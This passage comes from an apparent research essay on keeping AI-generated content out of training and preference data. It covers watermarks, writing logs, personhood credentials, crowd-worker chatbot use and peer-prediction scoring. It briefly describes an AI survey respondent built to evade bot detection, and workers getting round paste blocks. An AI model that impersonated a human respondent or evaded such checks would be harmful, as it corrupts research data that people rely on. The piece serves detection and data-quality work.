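All of these laws call for marking AI output, not human writing. An unmarked text may come from a person, but it may also be AI output that was too short to mark, came from a system that doesn't watermark, or lost its mark in editing. Even a working test rules out only one source, and Anthropic states that its own test can't confirm that a person wrote a text or recognise the output of another company's AI.

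Invented but plausible figures show how quickly these gaps add up. Suppose half of all new articles are AI-written. Of those, 80% come from systems that watermark, 90% of the watermarked articles are long enough for the mark to be detected, and the mark survives editing in 80% of those long enough. Then 57.6% of AI articles have a readable mark (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8). If the developer can test for every company's mark and discards the articles it finds, AI articles still make up about 30% of the remaining collection. If the developer has detectors for only half of the marked text, the share is about 42%, a small improvement on the 50% it would be with no filter.

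Access to the detectors should become easier. According to Freshfields, the Code requires companies to make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027. They can, for example, use a standard interface that passes each query to the right detector, or a shared detector run by a group of companies. With either option, users wouldn't have to try each company's tool in turn.

### Who is allowed to read the marks

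Article 50 does not require anyone to check for marks before training a model. It applies only to those who offer AI systems and those who publish the output. The European Commission strongly encourages websites and other distributors to preserve marks, but doesn't oblige them to. China comes closest to requiring checks. Its online platforms must check uploaded files for hidden labels and tell readers what they find, but companies assembling training data have no such duty.

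An AI company might not be able to read the marks. The Code, by Bontcheva and colleagues, lets companies restrict text watermark detectors to verified experts with a legitimate need, at least until the technology improves, because text watermarks are less reliable than those in images. Commercial developers are not among the experts it lists. Anthropic's limits on who can use its test are in line with the Code.

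Research and educational institutions are on that list, and the Code gives them free use of the detectors with no limit on the number of requests. A university library could therefore test a large collection and publish a list of the marked documents for any developer to use. Each result can come as a signed record with a timestamp and a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text, so other people could confirm which version the library tested. Nobody seems to have tried this on a training corpus, and a company might object to answering a billion requests that mainly help its competitors.

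The library would also need to know how often the detectors make mistakes. Under the Code, detectors should have low error rates across varied samples, and marks should survive copying and modification, according to PLMJ's summary. A company can show the authorities that it meets these standards without showing the public. WITNESS (2026), a human rights organisation, asked during the drafting for summaries of the test results to be made public. Without error rates, a developer can't calculate how much AI text a filter has missed.

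### Adding marks to an ordinary detector

The strongest argument for the laws is that they could supplement detectors. A few large companies probably produce much of the AI text on the web, and most of the best-known ones have signed the Code. Checking for their marks takes only simple arithmetic on the words, so it should cost far less than running a commercial detector on every page. A watermark test also should not flag people for writing plainly or in a second language, because it looks for a pattern that only the key can produce.

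The example detector in the previous section cut the AI-written share of a collection from half to 9.2%. If a developer first removed the 57.6% of AI texts with readable marks, the same detector would cut the share to about 4%. This assumes the detector does equally well on marked and unmarked texts. In practice, both methods will miss some heavily edited texts, so the real gain would be smaller.

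Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder to cover with labelling laws. The EU's rules apply to complete AI systems released under open-source licences, but not to models released as components for others to build on. The European Commission encourages the makers of those models to add marks anyway. Anyone who turns such a model into a product for the EU market has to mark its output, but this duty doesn't cover people who run the model at home. As checks on marked text improve, people who want to hide their use of AI will have more reason to choose these models, and the share of AI text that is unmarked could grow.

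The laws also don't help developers filter text that already exists. Companies don't have to mark anything their systems produced before 2 August 2026, so more than three and a half years of chatbot output since ChatGPT's release can stay unmarked. Older systems could also lawfully keep producing unmarked text for another four months. The duty to label is slightly stricter, since a publisher who releases an old AI-written article on a public issue today must label it unless an editor has reviewed it. But developers still have to rely on detectors for web pages archived from those years or leave the pages out.

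## Can writers prove that a text is their own work?

A developer could collect only texts whose writers have supplied evidence that they wrote them, instead of looking for watermarks on AI text. This would leave out human texts that lack such evidence, but that does less harm than letting in AI texts that lack a watermark.

### Timestamps

A trusted timestamp shows that a text existed by a certain time. It relies on a hash, a short code that is computed from the text and changes if the text does. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from the code or to write another text that matches it.

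The writer's computer sends a hash of the text to a timestamping service, which adds the date and time and signs the result with a secret key. Years later, anyone who has the text can recompute the hash and check the signature. The service never receives the text, so the writer can keep it private.

A timestamp proves that a text existed by a certain date, but the text could be much older, since anybody could timestamp *Hamlet* today. It also doesn't show who wrote the text. Most pre-AI text can't benefit, because if an author first timestamps a 2019 essay in 2026, the timestamp proves only that the essay existed by 2026. But timestamps made now could help a developer in 2036 who wants text from before that decade's AI systems.

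### Content credentials for text

A content credential can include a timestamp and other information, such as which program created a file and how later programs changed it. The main standard comes from an industry coalition called C2PA, whose specification, *Content Credentials*, uses digital signatures to make tampering evident. The program or organisation that creates a credential signs it, and readers have to decide whether to trust that signer.

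Credentials are usually embedded in image and video files, but version 2.4 of the standard also covers text. The documentation of a public code library, PyPI's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, lists three methods.

| Kind of text | Where the credential goes |
|---|---|
| Plain text | In invisible characters within the text |
| Structured text, such as computer code | In a comment or a block at the top of the file |
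| Web page | In the page's code, or behind a link in it |

The invisible characters stay with the words when someone copies and pastes them, but the specification advises using them only where no other method is feasible, according to Docs.rs' *c2pa_unstructured_text*, the documentation for another library. That library can strip the characters out, and a program that cleans text for training might too. C2PA also lets organisations keep credentials in a separate repository, which would be safer for a large corpus.

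The standard therefore supports plain text, but a credential contains only what the program that made it recorded. If a man pastes a chatbot's essay into a word processor that doesn't track pasting, the signed credential could correctly show that he created the document there on 3 March, but it would contain nothing about the chatbot.

### Writing logs

A writing log records the process in more detail. The writing assistant Grammarly has a feature called Authorship that tracks what a person types, deletes and pastes in Google Docs or Microsoft Word. If the writer lets it read the clipboard, it can often identify the source of pasted text, such as ChatGPT or Wikipedia. The writer can share a report that colour-codes the text by source and includes a replay of the whole session.

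Grammarly's *About Authorship* acknowledges that the program can miss very fast typing and may not recognise a new AI tool. If a writer continues a document on another computer, the program labels the earlier text "Unknown". After Plagiarism Today's *How Grammarly Launders AI-Generated Content* (2025) criticised the program's reports, Grammarly promised to label text from Google's Gemini correctly and to change how it displays text that an AI tool has "humanized".

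Grammarly keeps a shared report for at most 12 months, which is too short for an anchor that should last for decades. A developer could save a copy, but would then need to show that nobody had altered it. In *Humanly*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present a writing platform that signs its certificates for this reason. They found no such signature in the public documentation of Grammarly, Turnitin or five other products.

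The writing platform Humanly issues a certificate that includes the writing rules, a log and a replay. Whoever sets a writing task can turn off the built-in AI assistant, block pasting and set a time limit. The platform also estimates whether a person or an AI agent did the typing. In a test with 17 human sessions and 20 sessions in which an agent operated the browser, it detected 17 of the agent sessions and flagged none of the human ones. With so few human sessions, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as 16%.

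Zhu and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limit, which is that a writer can read a chatbot's answer on a phone and type it into the editor by hand. Grammarly would correctly count those words as typed by a human.

### Telling composing from copying

People who compose a text tend to pause and revise more than people who copy one, so keystroke timing may reveal copying. Mehta, Kumar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Detecting LLM-Assisted Academic Dishonesty using Keystroke Dynamics* with two groups, mostly students. Both groups first answered questions unaided. Then the first group (34 people) typed out answers from ChatGPT, while the second (90 people) reworded AI answers as they typed.

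The researchers report how often a program misclassified genuine writing as copying and how often it misclassified copying as genuine writing. The paper defines these two error rates inconsistently, so it is unclear which is which.

| What people did with the AI's answer | Error rates, LightGBM | Error rates, TypeNet |
|---|---|---|
| Typed it out | 4.0% and 12.2% | 22.6% and 28.2% |
| Reworded it | 15.9% and 26.3% | 17.5% and 17.4% |

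LightGBM uses summary statistics, such as the average time between two particular keys, while TypeNet is a neural network that processes the keystrokes in order.

These error rates could be low enough for collecting text, though they are too high for a teacher to accuse a student. Suppose a developer pays for essays and a fifth of those submitted are retyped chatbot answers. If LightGBM made errors at these rates, between 1% and 3% of the essays it accepted would be retyped, depending on which rate applies to retyped essays and which to original ones. If the chatbot answers were reworded instead, they would make up 5% to 7% of the accepted essays.

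Performance could be much worse with a different group of writers or a different task. When the researchers trained LightGBM on two older datasets without AI-assisted writing and tested it on their own dataset, one of its error rates rose to 94.9%. It also missed about 97% of forgeries made with artificial keystroke timings based on a person's real typing, but detected all of them after the researchers retrained it on similar forgeries.

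*Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification* (Condrey, 2026) proposes a measure that should be harder to fake. It is the rank correlation, over the whole document, between the complexity of each word or word piece (such as how hard it is to predict) and the length of the pause before it. Condrey puts this correlation at 0.35 to 0.55 for people who are composing, because they pause to work out the difficult parts, and below 0.15 for people who are copying.

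A classifier that combined an approximation of this measure with six other timing features performed less well. On essays by 4,971 writers, it scored a genuine log higher than a fake one 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If both sets of scores followed bell curves of the same width, a threshold that misjudged genuine and fake logs at the same rate would get about a quarter of them wrong. Condrey works for a company that builds authorship tools.

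The method also works better for some writers than others. Condrey notes that people writing in a second language may pause to find words even when copying, which could make copying look like composition. People who dictate produce no keystrokes to analyse. *Decoding Chinese Pinyin Keystrokes by Comparing Transcription and Composition Tasks* (2026) explains that methods developed for alphabetic languages are hard to transfer to Chinese, because people type a word's sound and then choose the characters.

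### Personhood credentials and World ID

A log can show that somebody typed a text, but not whether the same person submitted fifty others under different names. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a digital credential that proves its holder is a real person without revealing who they are.

The holder first enrols with an issuer, such as a government, which checks that the holder is a real person who hasn't enrolled before. This check includes an offline step, such as an in-person visit or the use of a passport, because an AI system can't turn up at an office. The issuer then gives the holder a single credential, which they can keep on a phone.

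When someone uses the credential on a website, their phone produces a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that proves to the site that they hold a valid credential without revealing it. The site sees a pseudonym that works only there, so it can refuse the holder a second account but can't match them with accounts elsewhere, even if it compares records with the issuer. People could hold credentials from several issuers, so the system limits fake accounts without ruling them out. They could also lend or sell a credential, so Adler and colleagues want issuers to recheck holders from time to time.

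The best-known system of this kind is World ID, from Tools for Humanity, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded. To enrol, a person looks into a device called an Orb, which photographs their irises and converts the patterns into a numerical code. If the code doesn't match anyone already enrolled, the person receives a World ID. Some people also receive cryptocurrency for enrolling.

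About 17.9 million people had verified themselves by April 2026, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). The company had hoped for a billion, according to Business Insider, cited in InternetUA's *Точна причина невідома. Стартап Сема Альтмана зі сканування райдужки ока скорочує працівників* (2026). Fortune (2025) put the total at about 13 million in June 2025, so it grew by roughly half a million a month. At that pace, reaching a billion would take more than 150 years. EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* reported in October 2026 that proof of being human still required a visit to an Orb.

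A personhood credential is evidence that a real person holds an account, not that they wrote a particular text. Axios reports that World is working with the software companies Okta and Vercel on tools to confirm that a real person approved an AI system's actions. A valid World ID could therefore accompany work done entirely by a machine.

### Signed declarations

A writer can also promise that a text is human work. The Authors Guild, a US writers' organisation, lets authors put its Human Authored mark on a book after they sign an agreement that it contains no more than a trivial amount of AI-generated text. The Guild verifies their identity and charges non-members $10 per title. However, according to its *Human Authored FAQ*, it does not vet the books, because it knows of no truly reliable test. The Guild relies instead on the threat of legal action over its trademark.

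Someone who lies could have to pay damages, so the promise has some force. But the Guild would first have to discover the lie, and an author who retyped a chatbot's chapters would leave little evidence.

The Authors Guild has tightened its rules on using AI for ideas. In March 2026, its guidance still allowed brainstorming and outlining with AI, but its FAQ now accepts both "only at a very high level". Using AI to develop characters or plot is outside the spirit of the Guild's mark, even if the author writes every sentence. Timestamps and logs can't enforce this rule, because often only the author knows where an idea came from.

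### An essay that passes every check

Suppose a man with no firm opinion on compulsory voting spends an evening asking a chatbot on his phone about it, and finds its argument in favour convincing. The next morning he writes an essay making the same argument. He types it himself, without pasting or using an AI assistant, in an editor that logs his keystrokes. He then timestamps the essay and posts it from an account with a valid personhood credential.

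| Claim | Does the claim hold? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The essay existed by that morning | Yes | Timestamp |
| A real person holds the account | Yes, unless somebody lent or sold the credential | Personhood credential |
| The account holder typed the essay | Probably | Credential and log, if the same person used both |
| The typist composed the sentences while typing | Probably | Pauses and revisions in the log |
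| The argument is his own | No | None of the checks covers this |
| He would hold this view without the chatbot | Probably not | None of the checks covers this |

Every record is accurate and the man hasn't cheated. But like the handwritten essay on immigration in the first section, his essay is weak evidence of what people think without AI influence.

A declaration could help if each writer had to state whether they had discussed the subject with an AI system in the past year. The developer could then keep the essays of those who had in a separate group. Writers would have little reason to lie if the answer didn't affect their pay. But they still couldn't report influence they had forgotten or never noticed, such as that of an AI-written article they thought a journalist had written.

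### What certification costs writers

Logs of the writing process are intrusive. Grammarly collects sentences that a writer types and then deletes, along with any prompts to AI tools. Readers of a shared report can see all of this in the replay, unless the writer leaves the replay out. Someone writing about abortion or religion may not want a stranger to see the first draft of a sentence. Some writers might express safer opinions from the start, and a collection of their essays would then misrepresent what they think.

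In Zhu and colleagues' user study, 30 people tried each role. Those who only inspected the evidence gave it an average of 4.36 out of 5 for trust and fairness. Those who wrote while their writing was recorded gave an average of 3.73 on questions about accountability, proof and anxiety, and some were uneasy about how detailed the recording was.

A keystroke log can also undo the anonymity that a personhood credential provides. Mehta and colleagues cite a finding that 100 keystrokes are enough to identify one person among 1,000. Condrey suggests rounding the timings to five milliseconds, which should blur a person's typing rhythm but preserve the much longer pauses for thought. Condrey projects this benefit but has not yet tested it on rounded data.

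Iris scanning has met with more resistance. According to Fortune, by June 2025 Germany and Argentina had investigated Tools for Humanity over privacy, and Spain and Hong Kong had banned its scans. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, also lists investigations in Brazil, Kenya and South Korea, and reports that the project has in some cases faced fines and demands to delete data. Tools for Humanity told Fortune that it stores no personal or biometric data. But an article on longform.social says that anonymised fragments of iris codes are stored on several servers. The company needs some record of past enrolments to stop people from enrolling twice.

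Few people will go to this trouble to prove they wrote a comment on a news story. Comments would also often be too short for typing analysis, since Mehta and colleagues' LightGBM program worked on stretches of 1,000 keystrokes, or about 200 words. Certified writing will therefore come mostly from students, professional authors and others who are paid to write.

These burdens are easier to justify than a detector's mistakes because writers can choose whether to accept them. A writer who declines is only left out of the collection, whereas a writer whom a detector wrongly flags may never find out. This advantage lasts only while certification is optional. If schools or publishers treated uncertified texts as suspicious, writers would feel pressure to record themselves. Zhu and colleagues also warn against using certificates as a shortcut to disciplinary action.

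### How much certified text there could be

Thibault and Sorokin (2024) point out in *Biometric Key Logging in Authentic Learning Environments* that nobody can recover a keystroke log from a finished document, so existing writing can't add much to the supply. But authors can certify old books by declaration. AI CERTs, citing Publishers Weekly, reports a total of 5,000 titles by 3,000 members from the Human Authored trial. At 80,000 words each, those titles would contain 400 million words, or about 530 million tokens.

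Large models train on up to 36 trillion tokens, so these books would supply less than one part in 60,000. Even if all 17.9 million World ID holders wrote a certified 1,000-word essay every week, they would produce about 1.2 trillion tokens in a year, or 3% of a corpus that size.

The later stages of training need far less text. Tice and colleagues strongly affected how their models behaved by adding synthetic documents at the end of pretraining, and the 5,000 books contain about as many tokens as those documents. Novels and memoirs might not have a similar effect, because the synthetic documents were about how AI systems should act. The mark also doesn't give developers permission to train on a book, so they would need the author's agreement.

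Evaluation is the most practical use of verified human writing. A developer could commission 1,000 essays on chosen questions, block pasting, and record each writer's recent use of chatbots. At one hour per essay and $30 an hour, the writing would cost $30,000. The developer could then compare the writers' positions with a model's answers to the same questions, and repeat this with new writers each year.

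## Can preference data be collected from people who are not using AI?

A commissioned essay might take an hour to write, but a rater can choose between two model answers in a minute or two. Developers need tens of thousands of these judgments. Many raters work at home, where they can easily use a chatbot. If a rater asks the chatbot which answer is better and submits its choice, the dataset will contain AI feedback labelled as human.

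### How often people use AI for paid online tasks

In 2023, researchers estimated that 33–46% of workers on one Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) task used language models to do it (Xu and Malkin, 2026, *A Penny for Your Prompts*). MTurk is a website for small paid jobs, and the task was to summarise medical abstracts, which is tedious for a person but easy for a chatbot. When the task was repeated a few weeks later on Prolific, a platform that recruits people mainly for research, estimated AI use was 33–35% (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*). In a separate survey of people from a popular research platform, 34% said they had used language models to help answer open-ended questions (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025, *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*).

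The first two figures come from a task that invites AI use, and the third counts people who have ever used it, so they don't show that AI produces a third of all answers. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) measured the share of work affected in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* by matching the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users with the same people's Prolific records, which covered 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. ChatGPT had helped with only 1% of the submissions, although 68% of the workers had used it at least once. Twenty-one people accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions, and the rate did not rise over the three years. The true rate could be higher, because most of these workers also used other AI services whose records the researchers didn't have.

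The share of participants who appear to use AI varies greatly by platform. In summer 2025, Xu and Malkin ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and MTurk and flagged people who repeatedly pasted in outside text or admitted using AI. They flagged 8% of 50 participants on Prolific and 84% of 49 on MTurk.

Suppose raters are evenly split between two answers, and a chatbot always prefers the first. If 1% of raters copy the chatbot, the first answer's share rises from 50% to 50.5%. If 84% copy it, the share rises to 92%. So choosing a good platform may matter more than any safeguard a developer adds later.

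Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowd workers, 44 had seen answers generated by AI. Some of the others may have missed them, since the most experienced researchers reported them more often. Nine of the 155 said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey.

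Some answers may not come from a person. In 2025, the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI respondent that answered survey questions like a human and evaded detection, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*. Such respondents still seem to be rare. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a 2026 study that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies as probably non-human, compared with 16% of 400 responses from MTurk. The flagged answers were so poor that they probably came from old-fashioned scripts. Prolific funded the study and built the detector, and Westwood objects that outsiders can't test the detector.

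### Requests, blocked pasting and timing

The simplest safeguard is to ask people not to use AI. Veselovsky and colleagues tested this request, alone and combined with obstacles to copying, on 720 Prolific workers. Directly asking workers not to use AI and showing the text as an image cut estimated AI use from 27.6% to 15.9%. Asking them to write "in your own words" had almost no effect. Xu and Malkin asked 50 Prolific participants to agree to work without AI and later flagged none of them for using it, compared with 8% of participants who made no pledge. The groups were so small that this difference could be due to chance.

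Asking for human answers also deters some AI agents. When the survey did this, Claude's browser agent refused to complete it in all 30 trials. Perplexity's agent completed it in 7 of 30, and in all 7 it chose the option saying it could not guarantee that it would avoid AI. An agent built for cheating would presumably be less likely to disclose AI use.

Asking workers afterwards whether they used AI is less reliable. Veselovsky and colleagues found clear signs of AI use, such as leftover text from ChatGPT's web page, in the summaries of 31 workers, but only 11 of them admitted it.

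Blocking copy and paste makes AI less convenient, but it can also make the answers worse. When Xu and Malkin tried it on MTurk, they estimated that at least 27.5% of participants still used AI. Another 29% gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" to a question about data policy. About 14% sent no keystroke data, perhaps because they switched off the script that blocked pasting. The block also removes one of the best signs of AI use, which is pasting.

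The evidence on whether AI users answer faster is mixed, though many researchers treat very fast answers as suspicious. In the summarising task, people who admitted using AI finished about 22% faster. In Xu and Malkin's survey, suspected AI users took longer, with a median of about ten minutes against six, but the difference was not statistically significant. A minimum completion time can catch people who click without reading, but it won't catch someone who takes their time consulting a chatbot.

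### Questions with known answers

Developers can also mix in comparisons to which they already know the answer. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, study a system that pays a bonus to raters who do well on these. In one of their models, a rater reads carefully with probability θ and otherwise picks at random. The chance of getting the expected answer is then

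θp + (1 − θ)/2,

where p is the chance that a careful rater would give it. If p is 0.95, a careful rater will get about 19 out of 20 such questions right, and a guesser about 10. If p is only 0.6, the careful rater will get about 12, which is hard to tell from a lucky guesser's score. The questions therefore need nearly certain answers. They also have to look like the ordinary ones, or raters could save their effort for them. In experiments on Prolific, questions chosen this way revealed raters' behaviour better than standard attention checks, which tell people to select a particular option.

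A question that nearly every careful person gets right is probably easy for a chatbot too, so a rater who scores well either paid attention or copied a chatbot's answers. Some AI users may still fail because they use the chatbot for only part of the work. Xu and Malkin found that 67% of suspected AI users passed a simple comprehension question, compared with 91% of the others, perhaps because the suspected users clicked through the multiple-choice questions carelessly.

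### Identity checks and supervision

Identity checks address account fraud rather than AI use. The Association for Psychological Science reports that people buy and sell MTurk worker IDs on Facebook. Xu and Malkin found that 41% of participants in their MTurk survey had closely related internet addresses, compared with none on Prolific. This may mean that some of the MTurk participants were working together. A personhood credential could stop one person from running many accounts, but it can't show whether that person is using a chatbot.

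Platforms can also follow an account across many studies. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reply to Westwood* that this makes AI agents much harder to miss than a test on a single survey suggests. Two of the five researchers have worked for or advised Prolific. Long records should also help identify people who use AI, because a few people account for most of the use. In Sehgal and colleagues' data, removing the top 5% of users would have cut the share of AI-assisted submissions from 1% to 0.4%.

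The platform would first have to identify people who are not using AI, and workers' approval records would not help. Researchers approved payment for 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions, about the same share as for unassisted ones. They also paid for all 60 submissions in which workers had clearly used ChatGPT against the study's instructions.

The most direct safeguard is to watch people work. Velutharambath and colleagues suggest laboratory sessions or supervised online sessions for studies that depend on unaided answers. Xu and Malkin propose screen recording or the locked-down browsers that universities use for exams. A supervisor can also keep phones out of the room, which a script on a web page cannot do. None of these studies measured how much supervision reduces AI use, so the case for it rests mainly on common sense. Raters may also give more cautious judgments on subjects such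 as abortion if somebody is watching.

### Why a click is harder to check than a paragraph

Written answers contain clues to whether a participant used AI. Xu and Malkin asked participants whom they would like to have dinner with. Of 46 suspected AI users, 16 named a scientist or technologist, and six of those chose Alan Turing. Only one of the other 153 participants named a scientist or technologist.

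A preference judgment has no wording to examine for signs of AI use. If two people choose answer B, one after careful thought and the other because a chatbot recommended it, their records are identical. An unusual choice isn't evidence of cheating either, because honest people disagree about which answer is better.

About half of the AI-assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found included choices, ratings or other short fixed answers. Prolific's AI detector checks only open-ended text, so it doesn't check these answers. In 55% of the assisted submissions, ChatGPT had supplied something personal or subjective, such as an attitude or preference.

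A developer could ask raters to explain each choice. But a sentence or two is too short for most AI-text detectors, and a rater who copies the choice from an AI can copy the explanation too.

### Peer prediction

Another approach is to look for patterns across many judgments. Peer prediction scores raters by how well their answers match those of other raters, so nobody needs to know the correct answers. The basic version fails if several raters use the same chatbot, because their answers will match very often. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to give no credit for agreement that chatbot use can explain.

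The developer first has an AI model answer the same comparisons, then groups the comparisons by the model's answers. Within each group, the developer measures how often two raters agree on the same comparison, and subtracts how often one rater's answer matches the other's answer to a different comparison in the group. A rater's score is the average of these differences across groups, weighted by group size.

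For example, the AI might choose answer A in ten comparisons, while two honest raters each choose A in six of them and agree with each other on eight. If the raters' answers were unrelated, they would match 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

| | Both judge for themselves | First rater copies the AI | Both copy the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater chooses A | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
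| Second rater chooses A | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Agreement on the same comparison | 80% | 60% | 100% |
| Agreement across different comparisons | 52% | 60% | 100% |
| Score | 0.28 | 0 | 0 |

The two copiers agree every time but score zero, because the AI's answer already accounts for all their agreement. The honest raters score higher because they often reject the AI's choice on the same comparisons, which suggests both noticed something in the answers. When raters use a five-point scale, the method counts two ratings as a match if they occur together more often than chance would predict.

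In practice, raters who copy from a chatbot don't score exactly zero, because a chatbot can answer the same question differently on different days. Zhang and colleagues found that two sets of answers from one model remained related even after they controlled for a third set from the same model. But two people's answers were more closely related than that, so the method could work. The method is weaker when the developer and the raters use different models, but the developer can then calculate the score with several models and take the lowest result.

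To test the method, the researchers used 10,461 comparisons of chatbot answers, each judged by four people. They replaced some of the raters with simulated cheaters, who copied GPT-4, answered at random or mostly gave the most common answer. An honest rater scored higher than a cheater 85% of the time on average, compared with 70% for the best of four other methods. The advantage was only one or two percentage points on three sets of labels for hateful, offensive or toxic comments.

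At 85%, the two groups overlap, and a cutoff that removed most cheaters would also remove many honest people. The simulated copiers used AI for every question, while real raters may use it only for hard ones. The method's guarantee covers raters who sometimes copy and sometimes judge for themselves, but it is much weaker for raters who form an opinion and then combine it with the chatbot's.

The method also causes a problem when the data is meant to serve as an anchor, because a rater who honestly agrees with the AI on every comparison gets the same score as one who copies its answers. If a developer removed everyone with a low score, the remaining data would understate how often people agree with AI, and a model trained on it would move too far away from the AI's judgments. It would be safer to use the scores to choose raters for a supervised session, and to keep their judgments from that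 session whether or not they match the AI's.

### What a verified rater certifies

Even if all the safeguards work and a developer has judgments from real, attentive people who had no access to AI, those judgments may not record stable preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues examined two datasets in which the same people had rated identical or very similar material more than once. One person gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave harmfulness scores of 100 and 0 to two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems that differed only in wording.

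The researchers sorted 44 such reversals on identical material by likely cause. They judged that in 25 cases the rater had no real preference, as with the greeting. In 14, the rater seemed to have formed a view on the spot. One rater gave scores of 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, and may have found it balanced the first time and evasive the second.

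The less consistent raters also gave lower harm ratings, by about 13 points out of 100, so these changes don't cancel out in a big pool as random ones largely would. This explains why dropping the most inconsistent raters reversed 18.6% of the majority verdicts, as mentioned in the first section. Part of the link could come from the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to vary. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing these raters would produce a better model. Age, politics and other traits did little to predict who would be inconsistent, so a developer can't screen for it in advance.

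A developer can measure how consistent raters are by showing them some comparisons twice, a few days apart and with the answers in the opposite order. Repeating a tenth of the comparisons would add about a tenth to the cost. A rater's judgment is probably worthless if it changes when comparing replies to a greeting, but a change on a hard moral question may show that the rater sees both sides.

Verification during the session also can't remove the effects of earlier AI use. Sehgal and colleagues surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers and found that about 63% used ChatGPT at least once a week. A developer who excluded these weekly users would lose nearly two thirds of the candidates.

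### Cost, speed and secrecy

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert estimates that a small contract for human preference data, delivered weekly over six weeks, costs about $500,000. Developers often have to discard more of the early batches than of later ones because of poor quality.

Unreliable workers can more than double the cost of collecting human judgments. For *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), researchers paid people to decide whether "they" referred to one person or several. Crowd workers cost $40.98 per 100 examples, but the paper reports that 23 of the 41 did work too careless to use, which raised the cost to $93.33 per 100 usable examples. Local students cost $68.75 per 100 and were more accurate. At the students' rate, one judgment on each of 200,000 comparisons would cost about $138,000. Peer prediction needs at least two raters per comparison, which would double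 the cost. Comparing two long chatbot answers would take longer and cost more.

AI feedback is far cheaper than human feedback. A model could judge 200,000 comparisons of about 750 words each for about $5,400, at the price Desai and colleagues paid to have GPT-6.1 Sol classify texts of that length. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* warns that such prices are a misleading measure of the real cost of AI annotation, but they are what a developer pays.

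Human judgments also have to be collected repeatedly. According to Lambert, preference training works best with answers from the model being trained or a closely related one, so a developer can't build one verified dataset and reuse it for a decade. The developer could save money by training mostly on AI feedback and having supervised people judge a random sample of the same comparisons. If, in a sample of 1,000, the AI's judgments differed from the human ones much more on religion than on cooking, the developer could spend the rest of the budget on human judgments about religion.

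Outsiders can rarely tell what developers do now. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, nobody has released an open model with all of its human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The balance between human and AI feedback in the latest models is also unknown. Professional workforces produce much of the data for the most popular models, so AI use among those raters could be higher or lower than on Prolific or MTurk. A developer could answer some of these questions without releasing any data by publishing its rules on AI use, the share of judgments it discarded and how often raters repeated their own choices.

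### When AI help could improve a judgment

Keeping AI away from raters is not always desirable. If one of two answers gets a tax rule wrong, an unaided rater may prefer whichever sounds more confident, while a rater with a good AI system could find the mistake. Velutharambath and colleagues asked researchers whether it was acceptable for workers to use AI help. About half of the 120 who answered thought it could be partly acceptable, for example for factual tasks or polishing grammar, and only 14 said it was never acceptable. The usual condition is that workers declare it, so that researchers can analyse those answers separately.

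There is some evidence that AI help can improve accuracy. In Veselovsky and colleagues' experiments, summaries that appeared to be AI-written kept 40% of the essential keywords, compared with 31% for human ones. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that, when labelling texts, AI models agreed more closely with the human coders of published studies than crowd workers did.

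The same AI help can distort a record of people's values. The AI-written summaries were also much more alike. Zhang, Xu and Alvero found that AI answers to survey questions were more uniform and more positive than human ones, especially about social groups. This uniformity may not matter much in a summary, but in preference data it could hide the disagreements that a developer wants to measure.

Many comparisons involve both facts and values. Two answers about assisted dying might differ in how accurately they describe the law and in how much weight they give a patient's wishes. A developer could first record which answer the rater, working without AI, thinks treats the patient's wishes better. The rater could then use AI to check the legal claims. If the rater used AI first, its explanation of the law might also change their view of what the patient should be allowed to do.

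## Who and what is missing from pre-AI and verified-human data?

A frozen corpus leaves out people who had published nothing before its cutoff date, and a verified rater pool leaves out anyone who can't meet its entry requirements. If their values differ from those of the people included, a model anchored to the data will represent those values poorly, even if the data are free of AI influence.

### People who came online after the cutoff

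The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, estimated that about 5.3 billion people used the internet in 2022 (*Two-thirds of the world's population uses the Internet*, 2022). Its latest estimate is 6.3 billion (ITU, 2026). The table adds figures by sex and age from ITU's *Internet more affordable and widespread* (2022).

| | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
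| People online | 5.3 billion | 6.3 billion |
| Share of world population | 66% | 76% |
| People offline | 2.7 billion | 2 billion |
| Women online | 63% | 74% |
| Men online | 69% | 79% |
| People aged 15–24 online | 75% | 86% |

The real increase may be smaller than a billion, because ITU revises its old estimates. It raised its 2024 figure from 5.5 to 5.8 billion in *Global number of Internet users increases, but disparities deepen key digital divides* (2025). If the 2022 figure was too low by the same amount, about 700 million more people are online now than in 2022.

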